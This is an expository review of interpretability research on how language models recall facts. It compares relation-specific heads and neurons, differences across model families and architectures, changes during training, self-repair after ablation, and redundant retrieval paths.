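| Capital of a country | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Language of a country | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Broader category of an object | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
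| Comparative of an adjective | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| First letter of a word | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% | 74% |

Removing the heads for capitals eliminated every correct answer about capitals without lowering accuracy on the other tasks. The heads for languages were almost as specific. Removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on other tasks by 29 percentage points, so some of those heads must have contributed to other tasks too.

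For the other tasks in this test, Elhelo and Geva chose ones whose heads overlapped by less than 15% with the heads they removed. The results therefore show that a model can have separate heads for different relations, but not how often it does. Elhelo and Geva also found that individual heads often implement several relations, especially in smaller models. A more demanding test would remove the heads for capitals and measure accuracy on other facts about countries, however much the heads overlap.

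Their method is also less reliable for some factual relations than for others. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores computed from attention heads' weights had a correlation of 0.85 with the heads' behaviour for capitals, but only about 0.45 for relations linking products with companies and works with locations. For relations like these, the method could miss heads that matter during recall.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran a broader transfer test on MLP neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, testing each of 12 relations against all the others, including closely related ones. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts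 per relation, with subjects absent from the selection prompts.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, each set of 3,000 neurons is about 0.4% of those considered, so two random sets would share about 11. The sets for a person's occupation and a player's position in a sport shared 297, which is far above chance but only about a tenth of either set (Jaccard index 0.05). The sets for mothers and fathers shared 2,053 (Jaccard index 0.52), but many of the same people were subjects in both groups of prompts.

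Zeroing a relation's own neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Some of the damage spread to other relations. In both models, zeroing the neurons for a person's sport also strongly affected answers about the person's playing position, but zeroing the neurons for position did not have the same effect on answers about the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can infer the position. Damage sometimes also spread between less similar relations. For example, zeroing the neurons for constellations lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is in.

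The size of the overlap between two relations' neurons poorly predicted how removing one set would affect answers about the other relation. The neurons for a company's chief executive overlapped considerably with those for its headquarters, yet removing the chief executive neurons slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. With 50 test facts, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, so small improvements like this may be noise.

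The pattern also differed between the two model sizes. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but harmed them in the larger one. Relations that share neurons in one model may therefore not share them even in a larger model from the same family.

The number of neurons removed also affected the results. In the smaller model, removing 50 neurons for constellations reduced accuracy on that relation from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after Liu and colleagues removed 50,000 neurons for it. Average accuracy on other relations stayed fairly stable until they had removed about 3,000 to 10,000 neurons. A study that removes more neurons will find more sharing, but some of this may be general damage to the model. Removing 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to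 zero.

A neuron that seems specific to a relation could also be responding to the wording of its prompts, since Liu and colleagues used the same kind of template to find the neurons and to test them. When they translated the test prompts into five other languages, removing the neurons found in English usually lowered accuracy in those languages too, so English wording is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Testing new English phrasings would show whether the neurons also matter for paraphrased prompts.

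In both transfer tests, some components mattered much more for one relation than for most others, and Liu and colleagues found that related facts can depend on some of the same neurons. There is more evidence that recall generally follows the same broad steps (enriching the subject, bringing in the relation and combining the two) than that it generally relies on any particular set of heads or neurons. A circuit for capitals is therefore a reasonable guide to which steps to look for in another relation, but researchers still have to test which components carry them out.

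## Whether different models recall facts in the same place

Most of the evidence for the standard account comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J. Later models differ from these in design, size and training data, and any of these differences could change which components carry out the steps. Liu and colleagues found that these components differ between two sizes of Llama 2. Researchers comparing models ask, for instance, whether early MLPs or early attention contribute more at the last subject token, and how many heads a model needs for recall.

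### Three tests on seventeen models

The broadest comparison comes from Choe and colleagues, who tested five GPT models, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled DeepSeek models, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models further on text from its larger R1 model, so each keeps the architecture of the model it started from. Choe and colleagues used 100 facts that the models completed correctly, and all three of their tests acted on the last token of the subject.

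One test, causal tracing, restored the output of a single attention or MLP layer at a time. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs generally had the strongest effects. In the Qwen models, early attention had strong effects as well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer.

Choe and colleagues also repeated Meng and colleagues' severing test, which restores a state at the last subject token while holding either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This test gave a different result. They severed the layers where the effects of attention and MLPs were most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery was lost.

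| Model | Recovery lost when severing attention | Recovery lost when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Severing MLPs removed most of the recovery in every model. Severing attention removed less of it in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, although early attention had seemed more important in Qwen in the restoration experiments.

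Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to alternative paths. When they sever one attention layer, information can still travel through others. An MLP block processes one token at a time, so severing it interrupts that processing directly.

The design of the severing test may also make MLPs look more important relative to attention than they are. In a clean run, an early attention head at "Needle" can gather information from "Space", and restoring the head's clean output brings that information into the corrupted run. In the severing test, only the state at "Needle" is clean. "Space" is still noisy, so attention has little useful information to read from it even before anything is severed. The restored state also already contains whatever attention wrote in lower layers. MLPs read this state directly, so severing them can remove much more. Attention could be important in a clean run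 and still seem unimportant in this test.

Choe and colleagues then knocked out attention or MLPs by setting their outputs to zero over five consecutive layers. Like Geva and colleagues, they measured what share of the top 50 tokens fitted the subject, but they also accepted near-synonyms that scored at least 0.7 on an automatic similarity measure. (At that threshold, "computer" matches "laptop" but "movie" does not match "cinema".) Knocking out early MLPs greatly lowered the share in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, knocking out early attention also lowered it greatly.

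Choe and colleagues regard knockout as the more reliable test of attention, but it doesn't fully settle the question. Zeroing five layers can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to recall, and the test counts words related to the subject rather than measuring the probability of the right answer. Early attention might also matter only because it joins the parts of a name, which any task involving that name would require. To check this, they repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention still stood out in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so joining the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation.

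The division between families has exceptions. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also had a marked effect under restoration. Llama-3.1-8B followed the GPT pattern under both restoration and knockout, but Llama-3.2-3B followed it only under restoration. Knocking out early attention in Llama-3.2-3B clearly lowered the share of related tokens, as it did in most of the Qwen models. A model's family therefore does not reliably predict the result, and the tests also conflict outside Qwen.

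The distilled DeepSeek models partly resembled their base models. Under restoration, the Qwen-based models showed effects of both attention and MLPs, while the Llama-based model showed no clear effect of attention. Under knockout, the Llama-based model depended on early MLPs, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based model depended on both attention and MLPs. Knockout results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model were inconsistent.

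Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that might explain the pattern. They compared MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, the tokenizer and vocabulary size. Early attention stood out in only some of the models, and none of these features alone distinguished those models from the others.

### Whether shared keys and values concentrate recall

Another explanation of the difference centers on one of those features, the type of attention. An attention head uses queries and keys to calculate how much to attend to each position, and values to determine what it reads there. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but have separate queries, which saves memory when the model runs.

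*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, concentrates a model's circuits in very few heads. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on 493 facts with single-token answers. Venkatesh removed heads in a greedy order, starting with the most important, and counted how many had to be removed to reduce accuracy by 80%. Venkatesh did this once with all the facts each model knew and once with only the facts that all three models in its family knew.

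| Model | Facts the model knew | Ablations for those facts | Ablations for shared facts | Shared facts as a share of those it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 | 92% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 | 32% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 1 | 1 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

The contrast is large, but one ablation removes more from a Qwen model than from a Pythia model. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts seven heads, compared with one in Pythia. If we count query heads, Qwen2.5-7B loses seven before its accuracy collapses, compared with four in Pythia-6.9B on the facts it knew. The gap remains large on the shared facts, where Pythia-6.9B loses 93 heads before its accuracy collapses.

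The jump from 4 to 93 may partly reflect a larger gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. In Pythia-6.9B, the gap averaged 0.65 on all the facts the model got right and 1.10 on the shared facts, which were easier, so the same drop in the gap would change fewer of the shared answers. The Pythia-160M result is stranger, because Venkatesh had to remove 135 of the model's 144 heads. Nine heads can hardly carry out the usual steps of recall, so the order of removal or easily guessed answers may have inflated the count.

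Venkatesh also concludes that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the same heads were most important for both sets of facts. But the two sets were much more alike for the Qwen models than for the larger Pythia models (see the last column of the table). In Pythia-160M, where the sets were nearly identical, the count didn't change either. A fairer comparison would use sets of facts that overlap equally in both families.

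The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain because the paper's table and one passage of its text give the number of ablations as one, but another passage gives it as eight. Venkatesh describes a partial backup route in this model, which fits eight better than one.

In the two larger Qwen models, the heads that mattered most were in the first layer. Ablation there cut accuracy by 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper is inconsistent about what was ablated, describing it in one passage as a single set of keys and values and in another as the whole first attention layer. In either case, every later layer receives a vector that the first layer helped produce, so the ablation could damage much more than factual recall.

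Results on the indirect object identification (IOI) task suggest that first-layer attention also matters for tasks other than factual recall. In both models, the most important first-layer heads for IOI belong to the same key–value group as the most important head for facts. Removing the most important IOI head in Qwen2.5-1.5B moved the logit difference between the two names from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model then favoured the wrong name. Removing randomly chosen heads from middle layers did no harm, so not every ablation causes damage, but this doesn't show that first-layer attention is specific to recall. A better control would measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text after the ablation.

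The families also differ in ways other than grouped-query attention. Pythia received ordinary sentences to complete, while Qwen received questions and answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such a change in format can greatly alter how a model answers. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure as well, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

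Pythia and Qwen also arrange their layers differently. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, as *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) points out in another context. Qwen runs them in sequence, so the input to each MLP block includes the output of attention in the same layer. Removing first-layer attention therefore changes the input to the first MLP block in Qwen but not in Pythia. This alone could make the first layer more of a bottleneck in Qwen.

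Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B also use grouped-query attention, but Choe and colleagues found that they depend mainly on early MLPs, so sharing keys and values is not enough to make early attention the main site of recall. However, Venkatesh's claim is about the number of heads, which Choe and colleagues did not count. Repeating the head ablations on these Llama models would test that claim directly.

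Grouped-query attention also can't be the whole explanation. The smallest Qwen model shares keys and values as the larger ones do, but removing its first attention layer cut accuracy by only 36%. Venkatesh describes the change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters as a phase transition, but three model sizes are too few to show whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

### Why studies of Qwen reach different answers

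*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives a third answer about where Qwen recalls facts. In its causal tracing of Qwen2.5-7B, early MLPs at the last subject token were the main site of recall, and early attention was secondary. The paper applied its gradient-based method and MLP knockouts only to diffusion models, so its ranking for Qwen is based only on restoring activations during causal tracing.

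| Test on Qwen2.5 | Where it intervened | Extent of each intervention | Outcome measured | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration, Choe and colleagues | Last subject token | One layer | Probability of the right answer | Early attention, with MLPs also contributing |
| Severing, Choe and colleagues | Last subject token | Layers with concentrated effects | Loss of recovered probability | MLPs |
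| Knockout, Choe and colleagues | Last subject token | Five layers | Share of tokens related to the subject | Early attention in most models |
| Head ablation, Venkatesh | Not limited to the subject | One key–value group at a time | Accuracy | First-layer attention |
| Restoration, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Last subject token | Ten layers | Share of lost probability recovered | Early MLPs, then attention |

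Venkatesh's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because the study ablated only attention heads and so doesn't show that attention matters more than MLPs. A model might need first-layer attention to form a usable vector for the subject and still depend on MLPs to add the facts. Removing heads throughout the prompt could also disrupt how the model processes the relation or the final position.

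The more direct conflict is between the two restoration experiments, which used the same kind of noise and looked at the same token. The most likely reason is the number of layers they restored together. Suppose that restoring attention recovers 5 percentage points in one early layer and nothing elsewhere, while restoring an MLP recovers 2 points in each of ten neighbouring layers. If the effects simply add up, the two methods give opposite rankings:

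| Layers restored together | Highest attention effect | Highest MLP effect |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 points | 2 points |
| Ten | 5 points | 20 points |

These numbers are invented, but they fit the finding that the effect of attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B was highly concentrated in one layer. Restoring layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as Zhang and Nanda found for MLPs in GPT-2 XL, and that would widen the gap.

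Differences in models and prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and took its prompts from Meng and colleagues' set of known facts. Choe and colleagues sampled from CounterFact, a larger set built for editing experiments. But Choe and colleagues found that both attention and MLPs contributed for the Qwen family as a whole, so the two studies may disagree only about which contributes more. Restoring one, five and ten layers at a time on the same prompts in the same model would show whether window length accounts for the difference.

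The findings on where attention affects recall are harder to reconcile. Choe and colleagues found the effect in the fourth layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Venkatesh found it in the first layer of the same model and reports that control ablations in other layers improved accuracy. If recall required fourth-layer attention, removing it should lower accuracy. That attention may instead carry useful information that the model can also get elsewhere, so restoring it would help but removing it would do little harm.

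Early attention and early MLPs both seem to contribute to recall in Qwen2.5, but which appears to contribute more depends on the method. Researchers who want to edit facts in Qwen have some reason to examine attention as well as MLPs. The evidence is too weak to say that Qwen stores facts in attention instead of in MLPs.

### Diffusion models, mixtures of experts and speech

All the models discussed so far produce text from left to right. Masked diffusion models start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Each token's representation can therefore include information from later tokens, so the model could combine the information about a name at any of the name's tokens, not just the last.

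*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that early MLPs at the last subject token were the main early site of recall in the two diffusion models it examined most closely. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern, including its secondary attention effect. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it is stronger evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on left-to-right training. The paper also tested three pairs of models, each with one left-to-right and one diffusion model. Five of the six had their strongest MLP effect at the last subject token. The exception, a small diffusion model that started from GPT-2 Medium, had it at the first subject token.

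The peaks were lower in the diffusion models. Even when both models in a pair gave a fact similar probabilities, the highest effect in LLaDA was 18–57% of that in Llama 3, and the highest in Dream was 41–72% of that in Qwen. The paper concludes that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Another possible reason is that noise in the subject can also reach the tokens before it, so more of the prompt stays corrupted when the researcher restores a single position.

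Lu and colleagues tested whether recall in mixture-of-experts models depends on individual experts. They used half of their prompts for each model to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test them. In the Qwen3 model, which sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, they selected layer 44 of 48. Restoring that layer's whole output raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average, and one recurring expert accounted for about 51% of this gain. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the logit difference slightly, so the effect depended on the fact.

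They found no such expert in Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. Restoring layer 19 of 32 raised the logit difference by 0.457. The expert they had selected contributed only 0.099, less than other active experts contributed on the same prompts. But the pair of experts that the model used for each prompt worked better than randomly sampled pairs, by 0.303 on average, so the smallest unit with a specific effect was the pair.

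These results concern the final position, where the model makes its prediction, so they can't show whether early MLPs or early attention enrich the subject. The comparison shows that a layer's effect can come from different arrangements of experts. It doesn't show why Qwen3 and Mixtral differ, because, as Lu and colleagues warn, the two models have different training and tokenizers as well as different numbers of experts.

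Changing the input from text to speech can change the results even within one model. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on a mixture of text and speech. With written prompts, the pattern was nearly the same as in Llama 2, with strong effects at the subject. The effects were much smaller and more diffuse when the prompts were spoken, although some remained around the subject.

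This could mean that the speech training made only partial use of the recall process that Llama 2 had learned from text, or it could come from the measurements. Modica and colleagues produced the prompts with a speech synthesiser, and an automatic transcription of them had a word error rate of 19%. They also had to estimate which part of the sound corresponded to the subject. A spoken word usually covers several speech tokens, so restoring one of them may recover less than restoring a text token that represents a whole word. Modica and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the weaker effects come from the model or from noise and imperfect alignment.

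### How components change during training

Training can also change a model's components while its answers remain correct. Hakimi and colleagues tracked factual recall across 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used 160 facts covering ten relations, such as a country's capital and a film's director. The model reached 80% accuracy on locations after about 104 billion tokens of training, and on people's names after about 293 billion.

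Running patching experiments on 40 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much computation, so they used a method called information flow routes. It starts at the output and works backwards, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. They then sorted the heads by how widely each contributed. General heads contributed to tokens throughout the sentence, while answer-specific heads contributed only when the model produced the answers to particular facts.

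The number of active heads rose from 113 in the earliest snapshot to 423 in the final model. Throughout training, the general heads overlapped well with the final model's general heads. The set of answer-specific heads was the least stable. Even in the last snapshot before the final model, its Jaccard index with the final set was only about 0.2.

That snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training, while the final model had seen about 2.7 trillion, so the low overlap reflects changes over more than two thirds of training. Comparisons between neighbouring snapshots, typically about 21 billion tokens apart, better show how quickly heads change roles. On average, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role from one snapshot to the next, while an answer-specific head had a 48% chance. About 29% of answer-specific heads had become inactive by the next snapshot, and another 21% had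 begun to contribute more broadly to a relation.

Some of this turnover probably comes from the threshold. Answer-specific heads contribute to few facts, so a small change in one contribution can move a head in or out of the category. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but this doesn't show how many of the individual changes would remain with a different threshold.

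MLP blocks looked steadier, and most kept a general role. But the model has only 32 of them, each with thousands of neurons, so a block could keep contributing to every answer even if the neurons responsible changed completely. Hakimi and colleagues also used a much higher threshold for MLPs (0.9, versus 0.1 for heads) and caution that both the threshold and the size of the blocks may make MLPs look more general. The contrast between changing heads and stable MLPs may therefore depend partly on the units they chose to compare.

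Their experiment also doesn't show whether the steps of recall stayed the same while the heads changed. The best evidence that steps can stay the same while heads change comes from tasks other than factual recall. Tigges and colleagues studied IOI, gendered pronouns, subject–verb agreement and a task in which the model completes a war's end year so that it falls after the start year. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, keeping as few edges as possible while reproducing at least 80% of each model's performance.

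The smallest model that learned IOI kept the same procedure even as individual name-mover heads changed. Models of different sizes developed the same types of head at similar points in training. Name movers, for example, emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Larger models generally had larger circuits, but a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably during training even when the procedure stayed the same. A change in the number of edges is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a new procedure.

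The similarity between models has limits even for IOI, because the same type of head can improve performance in one model and harm it in another. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared in the prompt and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 Small, they lower the score of the correct name, which harms performance. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they mainly lower the score of the repeated, incorrect name, which improves performance.

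## Why one fact can have several working paths

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention helped the model recall facts, yet removing attention outside the first layer did not hurt recall. This makes sense if the model can reach the same answer in more than one way. Having several paths can also lead noising and denoising experiments to completely different conclusions about which components matter.

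### Two heads and two tests

Suppose attention heads A and B can each supply "Paris" on their own. The logit difference between Paris and Rome is 4 if at least one head works and 0 if neither does. Noising A alone has no effect, while denoising A alone recovers all 4. If the model instead needs both heads, noising A alone removes all 4 and denoising A alone recovers nothing.

| Test | Logit difference if either head is enough | Logit difference if the model needs both heads |
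|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A noised | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, A and B noised | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A denoised | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A and B denoised | 4 | 4 |

When either head is enough on its own, their separate effects don't add up to the joint effect of 4. Noising each head in turn gives a total of 0, and denoising each in turn gives a total of 8. Noising both heads at once would reveal their joint effect, but a model with 1,024 heads, such as OLMo-7B, has 523,776 pairs to test.

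The order in which a researcher tests heads can also affect which circuit they report. Suppose they permanently remove any head whose absence doesn't change the answer. If they start with A, they end up with a circuit that contains only B, and vice versa. Both circuits work, which is one reason repeated searches can return different ones.

The example assumes that both heads are active in the clean run. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so two heads that each contributed 4 would produce 8 unless a later component limited the total. Alternatively, B may become active only when A fails. Noising A then still has no effect, but denoising B recovers nothing, because B's clean activation contributes nothing. Neither test finds B if the researcher patches one head at a time. To find B, the researcher has to remove A and then measure what the other components do.

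### Self-repair after an ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) made this kind of measurement in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, probably the same set that Saynova and colleagues checked for surface cues. At the final position, they calculated each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its value from other prompts, let the rest of the model run normally, and recalculated the direct effects.

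In McGrath and colleagues' example prompts, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle layers. The researchers called the attention layers' response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

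Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later components also compensate for the loss of single heads. They tested several families of models on ordinary text rather than factual prompts, and defined the compensation as follows:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components sometimes restored more than the ablation had removed and sometimes very little.

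Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Before a model converts the final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the division scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head raises the scale by 2%. The logit becomes (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. It has dropped by only 0.21, so the head seems to contribute less than it does.

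Logit difference is less sensitive to this effect because it is usually smaller than the logit itself. If the right answer leads by 4 and the head contributes 0.5 to that lead, removing the head leaves 3.5 × 1.02, or 3.57, a fall of 0.43 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They advise avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most, or holding the normalisation fixed.

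Erasure accounts for another part of the repair. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The definition above counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, even though the model has no backup path to the answer. The 0.3x drop correctly measures the earlier component's net contribution. When a backup head takes over, however, the drop is smaller than the original head's contribution in a normal run.

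Adjacent layers often cancel part of each other's output, even without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output could instead make the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the earlier layers.

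Patrawala and colleagues caution that this compensation may be separate from the cancellation they observed in normal runs, and they didn't test factual recall. Still, their results suggest that the relationship between ablation effects and direct effects may differ between GPT-2, the source of much of the early evidence on recall, and newer models.

Ablation remains useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair matters more for components near the cut-off, because whether a researcher includes them may depend on how much repair each one receives.

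### Alternative paths at the subject

McGrath and colleagues measured redundancy at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Hochman and colleagues looked for it earlier, in the layers that process the subject. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German". The search for a path has three steps:

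1. Lock the subject. The researchers copy the subject's vectors after a chosen layer into all later layers, so the later layers do no further work on them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the path.
2. Isolate a candidate path. To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers feed the subject's initial vectors directly into layer 4, and layer 4's output directly into layer 8. The skipped layers receive vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Any later token that attends to the subject at a skipped layer therefore reads information about Gates.
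3. Search greedily. From the initial vectors, the researchers make the longest jump that still produces "German". In the example, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", so the path starts at layer 4. From there, the longest successful jump leads to layer 8. They continue until they reach the end layer or the subject's vectors are already sufficient.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to finish by the end layer found in step 1, which let them find alternative paths that finish later.

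| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean end layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean end layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

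The path lengths count the initial vectors as a step, so the average main path uses about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. This supports the view that several early layers enrich the subject, and is evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves the fact. The paper's title describes retrieval as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than LLaMA because about two thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip no layers.

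The percentages for alternative paths include any working path that isn't identical to the main path, so an alternative may share layers with it. A path counts as working if the right answer is still the model's top prediction, even if the answer's probability has fallen sharply. Two paths can therefore count as equivalent even though one supports the answer much more weakly.

In another experiment, Hochman and colleagues combined the early steps of a main path with the later steps of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one new combination worked for 35.4% of LLaMA's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's. The models can therefore use more paths than the two the search found for each fact. The researchers regard their estimate of redundancy as a lower bound because a greedy search tries only some combinations of layers.

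Path length varied by relation, but the ranking of relations differed between LLaMA and Qwen, and between main and alternative paths. Among relations with at least 50 prompts, broad ones such as the continent of a place sometimes required fewer layers than specific ones such as the headquarters of a company. Relations also differed in which layers they used, so the average path describes some kinds of fact better than others.

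### How the filler changes the alternative paths

The skipped layers need an input, and vectors about Bill Gates could influence the outcome by giving later tokens evidence for "English". To check this, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but gave each skipped layer the output of the most recent layer on the path, so the model received no information about another person.

The main paths hardly changed. In LLaMA, their mean length went from 5.91 to 5.88 and their mean end layer from 4.61 to 4.65. The stable length is more informative than the stable end layer, which is weak evidence of robustness because the search used the same upper limit both times.

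Alternative paths were similar in length but ended later. The mean end layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. The share of LLaMA paths using layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% to 9–15%. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier, and that without it the greedy search can delay the computation. The existence of an alternative path therefore seems more robust than its location.

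It is also unclear whether the models ever use these paths on their own. The researchers create a path by feeding a layer vectors that skipped several earlier layers, which never happens in ordinary use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers might not enrich the subject in a normal run, and that the alternative paths could be leftovers from training. Their results show that the later layers can enrich the subject under intervention, but not that the model keeps those layers as a backup or would switch to them if the main path failed.

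When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the subject's vectors from the end of the main path and filled all the earlier layers with information about another subject, LLaMA answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens must also have relied on information from the subject's earlier layers. For about 15% of all paths, they relied on information from the first layer. The researchers didn't expect this, because the model should not yet have computed the attribute there. Later tokens may copy the subject's identity early and then help to retrieve the fact themselves.

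### Separate routes for facts learned in fine-tuning

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* that models can retrieve facts at token positions outside the subject, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, a small Llama 3 model and a small Gemma model on descriptions of about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They then tested whether the models could complete prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" with the right co-star's name.

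Dynamic weight grafting uses two copies of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. For each token in the prompt, researchers choose which copy's weights process it. If using the fine-tuned weights only for "Brad Pitt" is enough to recall the new fact, the model can retrieve it while processing the name, and the original weights can carry it to the answer. If using them only for the last token is enough, the model can retrieve the fact there from a representation of the actor that contains nothing about the new film. Unlike patching an activation, grafting weights doesn't overwrite what earlier layers contributed to it.

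An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's top five predictions. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two positions reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Using the fine-tuned weights at only one place in the input was sometimes enough to recall a fact. In Gemma, using them only at the last token gave 53% accuracy, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. In GPT-2 XL, using them only at the first actor's name gave 28%. These models therefore fall between the two extremes in the two-head example. Either route may be enough for some facts, while the model needs both for others.

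The route that retrieves the fact at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL performed much better than the other models when fine-tuned weights were used at every token except the last. Nief and colleagues suggest that tokens between the actor's name and the end of the prompt can extract the fact from the enriched name and pass it on. A study of GPT-2 XL alone could easily underestimate how much newer models retrieve at the last token.

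The researchers compared a model that had learned the test facts with one that had learned only the same kind of task, to see which components retrieve the fact at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, most of the difference came from the last quarter of the model, in the MLPs and the attention output matrices, which convert what the heads have read into a contribution to the residual stream. In the standard account, late attention heads extract an attribute that the subject's vector already contains, but here late MLPs also helped to supply the fact.

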